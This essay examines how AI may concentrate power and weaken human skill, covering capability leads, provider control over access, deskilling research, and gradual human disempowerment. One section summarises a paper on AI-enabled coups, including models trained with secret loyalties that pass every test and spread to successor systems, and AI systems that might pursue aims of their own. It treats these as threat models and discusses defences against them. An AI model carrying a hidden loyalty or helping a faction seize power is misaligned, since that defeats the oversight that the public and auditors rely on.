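*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. Some got an AI mentor on WhatsApp, and the others got a standard business guide. The mentor had no effect on average. Owners whose businesses were already doing well improved their results by 15 to 20 per cent, depending on the version of the paper, and those who were struggling did 8 to 10 per cent worse. Both groups asked the mentor for advice, but the struggling owners asked about harder problems.

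The difference probably has a lot to do with the kind of work. The support assistant had learned from good agents' conversations, so it could pass their habits on to new agents, and a customer's question usually has a recognisable answer. A Kenyan shopkeeper had to decide which suggestions suited her shop, and a bad choice cost her money. If this explanation is right, AI will narrow gaps in routine work and widen them in the open-ended decisions that matter most for power.

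However, these studies compared people in similar jobs, mostly using tools that are now several generations old, and none of them measured power. A new support agent who catches up with a veteran gains no power relative to the company's owner, and may lose some, since the owner can now replace either agent more easily.

### What a lead is worth

Suppose that the capability of the best AI system doubles every 4 months. If $D$ is the doubling time and $L$ is how far ahead the leader is, both in months, then the leader's capability divided by the latecomer's is:

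$$\text{ratio} = 2^{L/D}$$

If capability doubles every four months, a 4-month lead makes the leader twice as capable as the latecomer, and a 12-month lead makes it eight times as capable. If the latecomer follows the same curve a year later, the leader stays eight times as capable, because both multiply their capability by the same amount each month.

| Month | Leader | Latecomer, 12 months behind | Ratio | Difference |
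|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| 24 | 64 | 8 | 8 | 56 |
| 36 | 512 | 64 | 8 | 448 |

The difference grows even though the ratio doesn't. Which one matters depends on the contest. If two sides compete for the same customers, the ratio probably matters more. If a dangerous project requires a capability of 500, the leader reaches that level by month 36 and has about a year before anyone else can carry out the project.

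Delaying a release for good reason can still create a lead of this kind. *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that Anthropic had planned to open Mythos to more users in February 2026 but took four more months to strengthen its safeguards. On the assumed curve, anyone who already had the model was one doubling ahead of the public during that time.

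The ratio grows if the leader can use its advantage to speed up its own progress. Engelbart recommended this for augmentation in general, and AI companies are well placed to do it because their product can help with AI research. Denar's *Anthropic шокираше*, a Macedonian news report, says that METR, which evaluates AI models, found that internal models were making Anthropic's AI progress roughly twice as fast, though with many uncertainties.

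Suppose the leader is 8 times as capable as the latecomer, and both double their capability every 4 months, which puts the latecomer a year behind. If reaching its present capability cuts the leader's doubling time to 2 months, the latecomer gets the same boost only when it reaches that capability a year later. During that year, the leader's capability grows 64-fold and the latecomer's 8-fold, so the ratio between them rises from 8 to 64 and stays there. If both had sped up on the same day, the ratio would have stayed at 8 and the lead would have shrunk to 6 months. It therefore matters a lot whether rivals can use the leader's tools for their own research or already have equally good ones.

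According to Help Net Security, Anthropic deliberately limited its November models' gains in designing language models and in making AI chips run faster, and performance in those areas stayed roughly level with Opus 5.5. This slows customers who use the models to build better AI, including those trying to catch up. It slows Anthropic too only if the company doesn't keep a better research model for its own staff.

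A leader's advantage can shrink if latecomers copy its models or if progress slows. One way to copy is distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers. If capability doubles every four months and copying cuts the lead from 12 months to 4, the leader goes from being 8 times as capable as its rival to twice as capable. Anthropic says its recent defences reduce the data that copiers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, which protects against models without safeguards and also protects its lead. If progress slowed so that capability doubled only once a year, a leader that stayed a year ahead would eventually be only twice as capable as its rival, and if progress stopped, the rival would catch up.

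A system that is eight times as capable doesn't necessarily give its holder eight times the power. Capability might be measured by the length of task a system can finish by itself, and finishing longer tasks doesn't help someone who needs permission, land or votes. A short lead is most dangerous where its holder can do something irreversible before anyone else catches up, as may be the case in cybersecurity. CNA reports that GPT-6 Cyber helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the kernel of Linux, a widely used operating system, and that 588 of these vulnerabilities were previously unknown. OpenAI disclosed 304 critical findings to the software's maintainers. A group that wanted to break into other people's computers would have kept those findings secret, and four months would have been plenty of time to use them.

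### What the provider can see, change and withdraw

A person who thinks with a rented tool depends on its owner, even if everyone rents the same one. The owner can often see what users are working on. Anthropic checks for patterns of misuse across many requests and by default keeps conversations with its new models for 30 days, according to Help Net Security. Some large customers can avoid this retention, and a few, including the investment firm Bridgewater, are testing a system that keeps the records on their own computers. OpenAI has made GPT-6 Cyber check in with the company more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour.

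These are sensible ways of catching criminals. But the same kind of records could show which minister a journalist is investigating or which company a bank is about to buy. Customers with little bargaining power have to trust that nobody will misuse the records.

The provider also decides what the tool will help with. When Fable's safeguards block a question about biology or cybersecurity, an older Opus model answers it instead. In early testing, the November version blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than the one before. A single company thus changed what all its customers could get help with in one update, and it could have tightened the limit just as easily. Users will mostly welcome the looser limit, and Anthropic says the protection is still as strong. Nielsen asks who should draw the line between safe and dangerous knowledge, and expects armies, open-source groups and companies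 to give different answers. He adds that with a brain implant, the company or its regulator might be able to reshape how users think.

The provider can withdraw the tool, or a government can make it do so. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to roll back public access to Mythos 5 on national security grounds, and Anthropic suspended it, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026). About two weeks later the government allowed the company to supply more than 100 "trusted" American organisations. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had no say in the decision to restrict access. It had lost access, while some early testers, including Cisco, kept a preview version, according to Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (2026).

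Competition limits this kind of control. If an open-weight model is 4 months behind, then on the assumed curve a customer who loses the best tool falls back only by a factor of 2. The force of a threat to cut someone off therefore comes from roughly that loss plus the trouble of switching, which may be the larger part. An office whose assistant has kept its calendar, files and correspondence for five years can't replace it quickly, and someone who can no longer do the work unaided has to accept whatever terms the remaining suppliers offer. Open-weight models protect people only as long as their makers keep publishing them and the lag stays short.

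### When a ruler no longer needs people

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe the most extreme form of concentration. Even a dictator now relies on soldiers to use force, civil servants to run the state, and workers to produce what everyone lives on. Any of them can refuse, leak the plan or change sides. The paper argues that AI systems more capable than people at most kinds of work would remove this protection, even in an established democracy, and describes three ways this could happen.

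A head of state or a general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader. These systems would be built to carry out even an order to fire on a crowd or ignore a court. The leader might begin replacing people to save money or keep up with a rival country, and decide to abuse the systems only years later.

The second route is secret loyalty. People inside an AI company could train a system to serve them while behaving normally in every test. If that system then helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. An army could eventually buy one of these systems and put it in charge of weapons, believing it to be obedient. A human conspirator would have to recruit officers one at a time, but a hidden loyalty in a widely used model would be in every copy from the start.

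A small group could also keep the best AI systems for itself. The head of an AI project might direct a huge number of AI workers to plan strategy, design weapons, break into computers and persuade voters, while everyone else used much weaker ones. The group wouldn't need an official position at first. It could use its advantage to gain money and influence until it was strong enough to take over.

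All three routes rely mainly on automation. Augmentation keeps people in the process, so in principle they could still refuse, but it can reduce how many people have to agree. Suppose each member of a conspiracy independently has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it. A plot that needs 1,000 people stays secret with probability $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000. If AI assistants let 100 people do the work of 1,000, the chance rises to about 37 per cent, and with 10 people it is about 90 per cent. These numbers are invented, and real conspirators choose their accomplices carefully, but the example shows that a ruler can become much safer from the people they rely on without replacing all of them.

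A would-be ruler would also face new problems. He would have to trust AI systems with his weapons and his administration, and if they have aims of their own, he may end up having seized power for them. This risk might deter a cautious person, but it makes a reckless person's attempt even more dangerous for everyone else. AI systems could also be more reliable than soldiers at refusing illegal orders, provided that someone other than the ruler trains and checks them.

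Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI companies set and enforce rules against such misuse, that auditors search models for hidden loyalties, and that several independent parties share the strongest capabilities. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. A conspirator would then have to corrupt several companies, which restores some of the difficulty of having to win the cooperation of many human staff.

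If AI systems replace the subordinates who carry out a leader's orders, those people can no longer protect anyone by refusing. How likely this is to happen is much less clear. It depends on AI systems becoming good enough to run an army or a ministry, and on states handing over those jobs before they have worked out how to check the systems.

### Whether a majority could restrain the few

*HIA and X-risk part 1* makes the main counterargument. Benson-Tilsen observes that dangerous people are usually stopped by a strong moral majority that disapproves of what they do. If only a few people have a powerful technology, a minority that rejects the common rules might capture it and escape control, or those who have it might gradually behave worse. If everyone has it, the majority becomes better at restraining such people, and perhaps also at working out what is right.

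As a rough calculation, suppose capability doubles every four months, so that a 12-month lead makes 1 per cent of people 8 times as capable as everyone else. They would have 8 units of capability against the majority's 99, so they would still be far weaker in total. If everyone then got the same tools, the balance would return to 1 against 99. The 1 per cent would need a lead of about 26 months to match everyone else combined.

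Adding up capability like this overstates the majority's power, though, because 99 per cent of people never act together. They have jobs and children, and they disagree about almost everything. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen notes that AI developers are a concentrated group and can therefore push harder on a particular piece of legislation than a scattered public can. He also suggests that people who miss out on enhancement might lose faith that they have any say in the future and stop trying to influence it, which would reduce the majority's power even if nobody tried to take it.

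The enhanced people might act together much more easily. Benson-Tilsen worries that a large early cohort could become a fairly cohesive community whose members make the same mistakes and express the same views, so that they are less likely to correct each other. Their intelligence might lead both the public and themselves to trust their judgment too much. They could then persuade society to let them build something it ought to forbid. This could happen even if none of them wanted power, because their ability and good reputation would be enough for the public to hand over control willingly.

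He was writing about people with enhanced brains, but the early users of a restricted AI model could form a similar group. They would have passed the same company's checks and would often consult the same model, which is another reason they might make the same errors. Such a group is easier to break up than one with altered genes because its members lose their special position once everyone else has the model, and this is a strong argument for keeping the early users' lead short.

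Wide access could also give more people the knowledge to cause a catastrophe. Nielsen expects this danger from both brain-computer interfaces and genetic engineering, and adds that many people want the power to dominate others. A majority can restrain a would-be ruler because he must hold power for years, which gives people time to organise, but it has far less chance of stopping someone who can release a virus in an afternoon.

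## How reliance on AI can weaken a person's own skill and judgement

A majority can restrain a dangerous minority only if its members notice when something is wrong, and they may get worse at noticing if they hand too much of their thinking to AI. Psychologists use the term "cognitive offloading" for handing part of a mental task to something outside the head. Writing a shopping list is an example, and so is asking a chatbot whether a lease lets the landlord raise the rent. Most offloading is harmless, but it can lead to dependence that people find hard to notice in themselves.

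### How dependence builds up

Imagine a translator who starts using an AI tool to draft her translations of commercial contracts. At first she compares every clause with the original. The drafts are good, so after a few months she mostly reads just the English, and she writes far fewer legal sentences herself. With less practice, she becomes slower and makes more mistakes when she has to work without the tool. She also misses more of the tool's mistakes, such as a "must" that has become a "may", because she used to catch them by thinking how she would have translated the clause. Her own drafts now look poor next to the tool's, so she relies on it even more.

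Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, suggest two reasons why relying on AI might lead people to rely on it more. First, once people are used to getting answers in seconds, working alone feels harder, so they are more tempted to hand over the next task. Second, people who never struggle through a problem by themselves don't find out what they can do, and may give up on problems they could have solved. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiments lasted about 15 minutes each, which is too short to show whether reliance grows in this way.

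People often use "deskilling" to describe several different problems. An experienced translator who relies on AI can lose a skill she once had. A trainee who uses the tool from her first day might never acquire the skill, and wouldn't know what she was missing. A translator who still has the skill might also accept a wrong clause because she is tired or trusts the tool. A refresher course could help the translator who lost her skill, but it wouldn't help someone who doesn't check the tool's output.

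### Losing a skill

The most direct evidence that people lose existing skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas. They compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the introduction with those in the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, 19 experienced endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures before and 22.4 per cent of 648 procedures after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

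In a Fortune article by Rogelberg (2025), Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, said the result surprised him and guessed that over-reliance was part of the cause. But the study was not randomized, so the patients in the second period may just have had fewer adenomas. It would also be odd for experienced doctors to lose a visual skill within three months. Perhaps they had got used to waiting for the AI to mark adenomas, a habit that might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

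A longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), suggests the opposite. It followed endoscopists at a single centre from January 2021 to December 2023, with AI in half of the rooms and patients divided equally between rooms with and without it. A commentary on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result "a reassuring signal". *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, which presents a later Norwegian trial, however, still describes the evidence as scarce.

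AI does seem to help endoscopists while they are using it. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* reports detection rates of 29.49 per cent with AI and 27.31 per cent without in about 17,600 colonoscopies. However, most of the extra adenomas were tiny, and doctors did not find a greater number of advanced ones. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that an American study of over 334,000 colonoscopies found a benefit for endoscopists at every skill level.

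Combining the gain with the Polish loss gives a rough idea of the trade-off, although the figures come from different hospitals. If AI adds 2.2 percentage points to the old detection rate of 28.4 per cent, and the rate falls to 22.4 per cent when doctors work without it, a hospital would have to use AI in more than about 73 per cent of its colonoscopies for its overall rate to rise. Patients whose doctors worked without AI would still be worse off.

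### Never acquiring the skill

The evidence on learning is stronger, because researchers can assign learners to AI at random. Bastani and colleagues (2025) did this with roughly 1,000 high-school students practising mathematics. According to the summary of the trial in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48 per cent better in practice than students without it, but 17 per cent worse in a later unaided exam. Bastani and colleagues also tested a tutoring version that guided students through the work. It largely removed the harm, according to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), an overview of this research.

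Liu and colleagues ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 adults recruited online. In the first, participants solved fraction problems, and some had an AI assistant that would give the answer if asked. The researchers then took the assistant away without warning. The AI group solved 57 per cent of the last three problems and the control group 74 per cent. But the researchers had excluded anyone who failed too many of the early problems, and weak participants in the AI group could pass that filter by copying the assistant's answers. When a second experiment used an unaided pretest as the filter instead, the gap shrank, with the AI group solving 71 per cent and the control group 77 per cent.

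The third experiment tested reading comprehension, and the AI group got 76 per cent right compared with 89 per cent for the control group. The AI group also skipped 8 per cent of questions, against 1 per cent for the control group. Liu and colleagues take skipping as a sign that people had become less persistent. However, the difference in skipping was not statistically significant in the second fractions experiment, and pay didn't depend on right answers, so people lost no money by giving up. The unaided test also came immediately after participants lost access to the AI, so nobody knows whether they would have done any worse the next day.

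Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied more experienced people in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a project that grew out of an Anthropic fellowship programme. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half could use an AI assistant that was able to write the whole solution. In a quiz afterwards, which everyone took without AI, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent, according to the news site PPC Land. The AI group wasn't significantly faster at the tasks either, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

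The gap was widest on debugging, or finding out why code doesn't work. The median programmer ran into three errors without AI and one with it, and Shen and Tamkin think that fixing those errors taught the group without AI how the library worked. If so, people who used AI learned less because they had fewer errors to fix. People also need debugging skills to supervise code written by AI. But the experiment was small and lasted only about an hour, and the participants had less reason to learn the library than if their jobs had depended on it.

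Several studies from 2026 cover much longer periods. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* cites a working paper by Strömberg and colleagues that uses 30 months of data on 26,811 Chinese secondary-school students. After the students adopted AI, their homework scores rose but their closed-book exam scores fell, and they later did worse on entrance exams. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* draws on millions of interactions with a commercial mathematics platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared, and concludes that students spent less time on problems and learned less from them. Neither study assigned AI at random, so their conclusions depend on how well the researchers ruled out other explanations. Their results are consistent with those of the short experiments, which makes it less likely that those experiments measured only a passing annoyance at losing the tool.

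Some learners seem to escape the harm. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI use in practice records were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those linked to the rosters of two elite contests. Two people can produce the same code with AI even if only one of them is practising, and a contest that bans AI tends to select the one who practised.

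Not all experiments find that AI weakens skill. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners who had learned with a code generator did about as well without it as those who had learned without one, both straight afterwards and a week later. This may be because they also had to modify code by hand between AI-assisted tasks, which kept them practising. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* warns that the experiments don't yet establish lasting skill loss. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) says that current evidence doesn't prove AI is eroding learning at scale, partly because company records show how people use their existing skills, not whether they are gaining new ones.

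### Accepting wrong answers

People can also go wrong with a tool on the first day they use it. In experiments published in 2026, Shaw and Nave gave people reasoning puzzles and an AI assistant secretly set up to answer some of them wrongly. People with the assistant did better than people working alone when it was right and worse when it was wrong, so some of them must have accepted a wrong answer to a puzzle they could have solved themselves. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender". The puzzles were short and little was at stake, and a lawyer might look harder at advice that could lose her a case.

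An MIT study of essay writing is better known but provides weaker evidence. In 2025 Kosmyna and colleagues used EEG, which records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp, on 54 people as they wrote with ChatGPT, a search engine or neither. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest engagement. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cognition-Induced Risks in Agentic AI Systems*, write that neuroscience experiments have "consistently observed" such a difference, but Liu and colleagues count the MIT study among those with small samples. Only 18 people returned for the session in which writers swapped conditions, the part that could have shown an after-effect. Brain activity during a task would also be expected to be weaker when a tool does some of the work, so the finding doesn't show that the writers had lost any ability.

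In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (August 2026), La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues classified the risks of AI agents at work. They took descriptions of 2,078 job tasks from an American government database and had gpt-4o-mini, a small language model, write up to five hypothetical scenarios for each in which something goes wrong. Of the 8,356 scenarios, 21.3 per cent concerned "capability erosion", and 97.0 per cent of those arose under augmentation. Most of these capability-erosion scenarios described workers who stop questioning or checking what the agent produces, rather than workers who lose a manual skill.

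None of these 8,356 scenarios is an observed incident. Workers from ten occupations rated a sample and mostly found it plausible, giving it an average of 4.03 out of 5, but La Malfa and colleagues say the percentages don't estimate how often anything happens in real workplaces. They used 222 real incidents to develop their categories but left them out of these figures. The 97 per cent partly follows from the definitions, since under automation no worker takes part in the task, which leaves hardly anyone who could stop checking. The study is more useful as a reminder that incident databases miss gradual changes nobody reports, such as a colleague slowly ceasing to read things before signing them.

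### Why average performance can mislead

A person can produce better work on average and still end up in a worse position. Take an insurance worker who judges 70 per cent of claims correctly by herself. With an AI tool she gets 90 per cent right, but after two years of using it her unaided accuracy has fallen to 50 per cent. If the tool works 95 per cent of the time, her average accuracy is:

$$0.95 \times 90\% + 0.05 \times 50\% = 88\%$$

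Her employer is pleased to see her average rise from 70 to 88 per cent. But when the tool is down, she now gets half of the claims wrong, up from 30 per cent before she started using it. If she had kept her old skill while using the tool, her average would have been 89 per cent. Losing the skill therefore lowers her average by only one percentage point, and the tool would have to fail half the time before her average fell back to 70 per cent. An employer who looks only at the average has very little reason to pay for practice.

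The calculation assumes that she notices when the tool has failed and goes back to her own judgement. If the tool gives her wrong answers and she accepts them all, her accuracy in those cases is zero and her average is 85.5 per cent, which still looks like a big improvement. The calculation also assumes that failures are random. In practice, an outage may simultaneously hit every insurer that rents the same model, or a fraudster may learn which false claims the tool accepts and send in hundreds of them.

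Her bargaining position also worsens. When she could still judge 70 per cent of claims alone, losing the tool would have reduced the share she could judge by 20 percentage points, compared with 40 now. A supplier that threatens to raise the price or withdraw the tool therefore has twice as much leverage over her as it did at the start, even though the tool hasn't changed.

Making the tool more reliable doesn't entirely solve this. La Malfa and colleagues cite Bainbridge's 1983 paper, *Ironies of Automation*, on the old human-factors worry that the more reliable a system is, the less people practise the skills they would need if it failed. If the insurance tool worked 99.9 per cent of the time, she would need her own judgement for only one claim in a thousand, and she would probably judge that claim very badly.

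### Writing, calculators and AI

A loss of skill is not enough to show that a technology has harmed its users. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, a king objects that writing will make people forgetful because they will stop exercising their memories. He may well have been right about memory, but hardly anyone would give up writing to get it back. Few people can now extract a square root by hand, and Licklider would have been glad never to plot another graph.

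This is a good reply to anyone who objects to offloading in general, but it is a weaker defence of current AI tools because they differ from calculators. A calculator almost never gives a wrong answer to the sum someone typed in, and its maker doesn't change how it adds from one day to the next. It also leaves the person to decide which sum to do and whether the result makes sense. An AI assistant can take over those decisions too, and a user who doubts its answer can ask it to check itself. The user may then stop practising the skills needed to catch errors, as well as those needed to produce the answer.

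Liu and colleagues add that people need some skills in order to learn others. A child who leaves fractions to a calculator and never masters them will struggle with algebra, but an adult who already understands fractions can safely use one. The same tool may therefore be harmless for adults and bad for children, so we can infer little about one group from evidence about the other.

### Tools that make people think

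How people use an AI assistant seems to matter as much as whether they use one. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of their AI group and sorted its members by how they worked. Those who pasted in whatever the assistant wrote, handed over more and more as they went along, or kept asking it to find their bugs had group averages of 24 to 39 per cent on the quiz. Those who asked only about concepts, asked for explanations along with the code, or had the assistant write the code and then asked questions until they understood it had group averages of 65 to 86 per cent, roughly as good as the control group or better. The seven who asked only conceptual questions were also the second-fastest group, after those who delegated everything.

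The groups had two to seven people each, who chose their own way of working. Those who asked for explanations may have been more curious to begin with and might have learned more under any conditions. The same problem affects Liu and colleagues' second fractions experiment, in which people who said they had mainly asked for hints later solved 76 per cent of problems, compared with 65 per cent for those who had mainly asked for answers. Bastani's tutor is better evidence because the researchers decided who got it. However, it largely prevented a loss, which doesn't show that students learned more than they would have without AI. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that people offload less to AI assistants when they get metacognitive feedback, which makes them think about their own thinking.

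A good design only helps people who use it. In the fractions experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter did so in the next pilot despite stricter instructions. AI companies already offer learning modes, but a tired student can leave one with a click. Liu and colleagues expect such features to help only a little, and want developers to train models for users' long-term ability as well as their immediate satisfaction. Such models may be hard to sell. A school can insist on a tutor that withholds answers, but an office worker with a deadline will probably choose a tool that gives them.

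### Which skills people need to keep

It would be absurd to preserve every skill, so people need a way to tell which ones they can safely lose. The skills that protect their agency are mostly those they need to notice an AI's wrong answers and to get by after leaving its supplier.

Shen and Tamkin make a similar distinction for programmers. They expect remembering exact syntax to matter less as AI tools spread, because a quick search can correct a mistake. Reading code, debugging it and understanding the ideas behind it will still matter, because programmers use these skills to judge the tool's work. By the same reasoning, the translator can safely forget the English names of forty kinds of shipping document, which she can look up, but she still has to be able to read the original contract closely enough to see what it commits her client to.

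Some skills are worth keeping even though a machine does them better, because other abilities depend on them. They include reading a difficult argument to the end, continuing with a problem after the first attempt fails, and knowing the limits of one's own knowledge. People who misjudge those limits won't know when to ask for help or when to doubt the help they get. It would be risky to leave these skills to specialists, as most people can with dam repair, because every voter and juror has to judge whom to believe, and the advice they get from AI may affect what they believe.

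The insurance worker could keep her judgement by deciding a few claims each week before seeing the tool's answer. Her employer would also have a record of her unaided accuracy, and could notice a decline before an outage exposed it. La Malfa and colleagues recommend regular skill assessments for workers who use AI agents. In her case the practice would raise average accuracy by at most a percentage point, so an employer would think it worth the time only if they cared about how she performs when the tool fails.

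## How people could remain in the loop and still lose control

Even if the insurance worker practises every week and keeps all her old skill, she can still matter less and less, because the tool improves every few months while her brain stays the same. If this happens to most people who work with AI, augmentation may be a stage on the way to automation, and people could end up approving decisions they no longer influence.

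### When only one partner improves

*We have to Upgrade*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people would lose control soon after AGI arrives unless they become superintelligent too, perhaps by connecting their brains to computers. The post gives rough guesses of 15 years until such an upgrade and 6 years until people lose control. One commenter put the chance of an upgrade within 15 years at essentially zero, arguing that nobody knew how to raise average human intelligence significantly and that testing alone could take that long.

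Even human enhancement that came in time might not help for long. In *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’*, Shulman (2023), who studies the long-run effects of AI, predicted that the available kinds of enhancement would let people keep up with AGI for a few weeks or months at most. AI research would keep improving the machine part of human-AI cyborgs while the human brain stayed much the same, until the cyborgs were "basically AI systems". Shulman still saw some value in early enhancement because it might help people make better decisions at the start, such as how to align the first AGI.

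Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a halt to AI development, also argue that augmented humans could not keep pace with AI. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare augmented humans to cyborg horses built with the technology of 1908, which could never have competed with the Model T. They accept that a cyborg horse as fast as a racing car is possible in principle, but say engineers would build the racing car long before the horse. They still want people to augment themselves, because smarter people might find a way to avoid the race. The analogy is about speed and leaves out the fact that people, unlike horses, own the companies building their competitors.

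A simple calculation shows how fast the human part could shrink. Suppose a person and an AI system contribute equally at first, and the AI's contribution doubles every $D$ months while the person's stays the same. After $t$ months the human share is:

$$\text{human share} = \frac{1}{1 + 2^{t/D}}$$

If the doubling time $D$ is four months, the person's share falls from 50 per cent to about 11 per cent after one year and about 1.5 per cent after two. An implant that doubled her contribution would restore her share to what it was four months earlier, and one that multiplied it by ten would gain her about 13 months. Her share depends heavily on the speed of AI progress. If the doubling time were a year, it would still be 20 per cent after two years.

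The formula adds the two contributions together, as if the AI could do everything the person does. If some of the work needs a person, Amdahl's law applies instead, and the person becomes the bottleneck. In a 100-day project, for example, the AI might work for 90 days and a person might spend 10 days checking the results. Skipping her checks would make the project about 1.1 times as fast, which is hardly worth the risk. Once the AI is 64 times as fast, its part takes about a day and a half, and her checks take up nearly 90 per cent of the time. Skipping them would now make the project about 8 times as fast. Her checks are as useful as ever, but her employer has a far stronger motive to skip them, particularly if a competitor already has.

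### Chess teams

Chess players have already experienced something like this. In 1998, the world champion Garry Kasparov drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov in a match where both could consult a computer. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten him 4–0 in rapid chess without computers. In a 2005 online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, two American amateurs with three computers beat grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov later credited their success to a better method of directing the machines.

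For years people cited that tournament as evidence that a human with a computer would beat either alone. Chess programs have since improved much more than players have, so a grandmaster who overrules one will usually choose a worse move. In correspondence chess, where games last for months and many events allow programs, people still decide which lines to analyse. But top-level games nearly always end in draws, so it is hard to tell whether the people add anything.

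A commenter on *We have to Upgrade* cited a pattern from the essay *Cyborg Periods*. In each field, people are at first better than AI, then people with AI are better than AI alone, and finally AI alone is best. In chess the middle period lasted perhaps ten or twenty years. A chess program has complete information about the position, and everyone agrees what counts as winning, so the middle period could last longer in fields where these conditions don't hold. For example, a doctor may know that her patient is hiding something or can't afford the treatment, and a committee that wants a "better" town centre has to decide what that means.

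People kept control of chess after computers became the stronger players. Tournament organisers ban computer help, and the public still wants to watch humans play. But a chess federation loses nothing by keeping programs out, while a bank or an army that did the same might lose to a rival.

### Whether a team beats its better member

The best-known evidence from outside chess is *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone, by a modest 0.23 standard deviations. Teams tended to fall short of the better partner when making decisions, and did better when creating something. They also tended to outperform the better partner when that was the person, and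 to fall short when it was the AI.

Most of those experiments predate capable chatbots, but two later medical studies suggest something similar. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett and colleagues, 2025), 70 clinicians diagnosed difficult cases. They scored 75 per cent with conventional resources. With an AI partner, they scored 82 per cent when they gave their opinion first and 85 per cent when the AI did. The AI alone scored 90 per cent, though its lead over the teams was not statistically significant.

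In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 members of the British public descriptions of medical problems. The AI models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, which was no better than a control group. Many of the people using the models left out details the model needed. The failure was in communication rather than medical knowledge, so a better interface might fix much of it. Both studies used models that are now old, and diagnosis from a written description suits AI unusually well.

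Many studies of augmentation can't show whether people improve on the AI's work, because they never test the AI alone. The Procter & Gamble experiment, for instance, showed that AI helped the employees but didn't measure how well the AI would have done without them.

A person who reviews an AI's decisions can go from helping to hindering without getting any worse at reviewing. In a made-up example, she reviews 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, catches 80 per cent of the AI's errors and wrongly reverses 5 per cent of its correct answers.

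| AI's errors per 1,000 | Errors she corrects | Correct answers she spoils | AI alone | AI with her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 45 | 900 right | 935 right |
| 10 | 8 | about 50 | 990 right | about 948 right |

With the weaker AI, the human reviewer adds 35 correct decisions to what the AI would get right alone. With the stronger one, she reduces the number by about 42, even though the team's total has risen and she may feel that the partnership has never gone better. A manager who counts only correct decisions will remove her. But the 8 errors she still catches may be much more serious than the 50 she introduces. If an uncorrected error does ten times as much harm as needlessly reversing a correct decision, she is still worth employing.

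### A share of the work and a share of control

A person who does 1.5 per cent of the work may still be in charge. A judge's clerks can do the research and draft the whole ruling, but the parties have to obey whatever she signs. A restaurant owner who never cooks can still close the restaurant. The upgrade post expresses the hope that people might become something like the amygdala, a small part of the brain involved in emotion, with a far larger artificial mind built around it. People would do little of the thinking but might still decide its purpose.

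Whether a veto gives someone control depends on what they can find out and what happens if they refuse. Suppose a bank manager must approve 2,000 AI decisions on loans in an eight-hour day. She has about 14 seconds for each, so her approval means very little. She might do better to study 20 randomly chosen decisions for 24 minutes each. If a fault affects 5 per cent of all decisions and she can recognise it, she has a 64 per cent chance of finding it on any one day and about a 99 per cent chance within a working week. She would probably find common faults this way, but she would have only a 1 in 100 chance of seeing one particular loan, such as a huge one to a fraudster.

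A person checking a bank's lending system needs evidence that doesn't come from that system, and the power to enforce a refusal. If stopping the system would halt all lending for a week, the bank will probably overrule her. A judge reviewing a clerk's draft is in a stronger position because she can read the draft herself, send it back or hire another clerk, and the court will wait for her.

### The economy, culture and the state

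The same problem could arise for whole societies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people mostly because they depend on human work and thought. Voters, strikers and customers also steer them deliberately, but with less effect. The dependence is easy to overlook because it has never gone away. If AI removes it, people could gradually lose influence without any AI system rebelling or any person seizing power.

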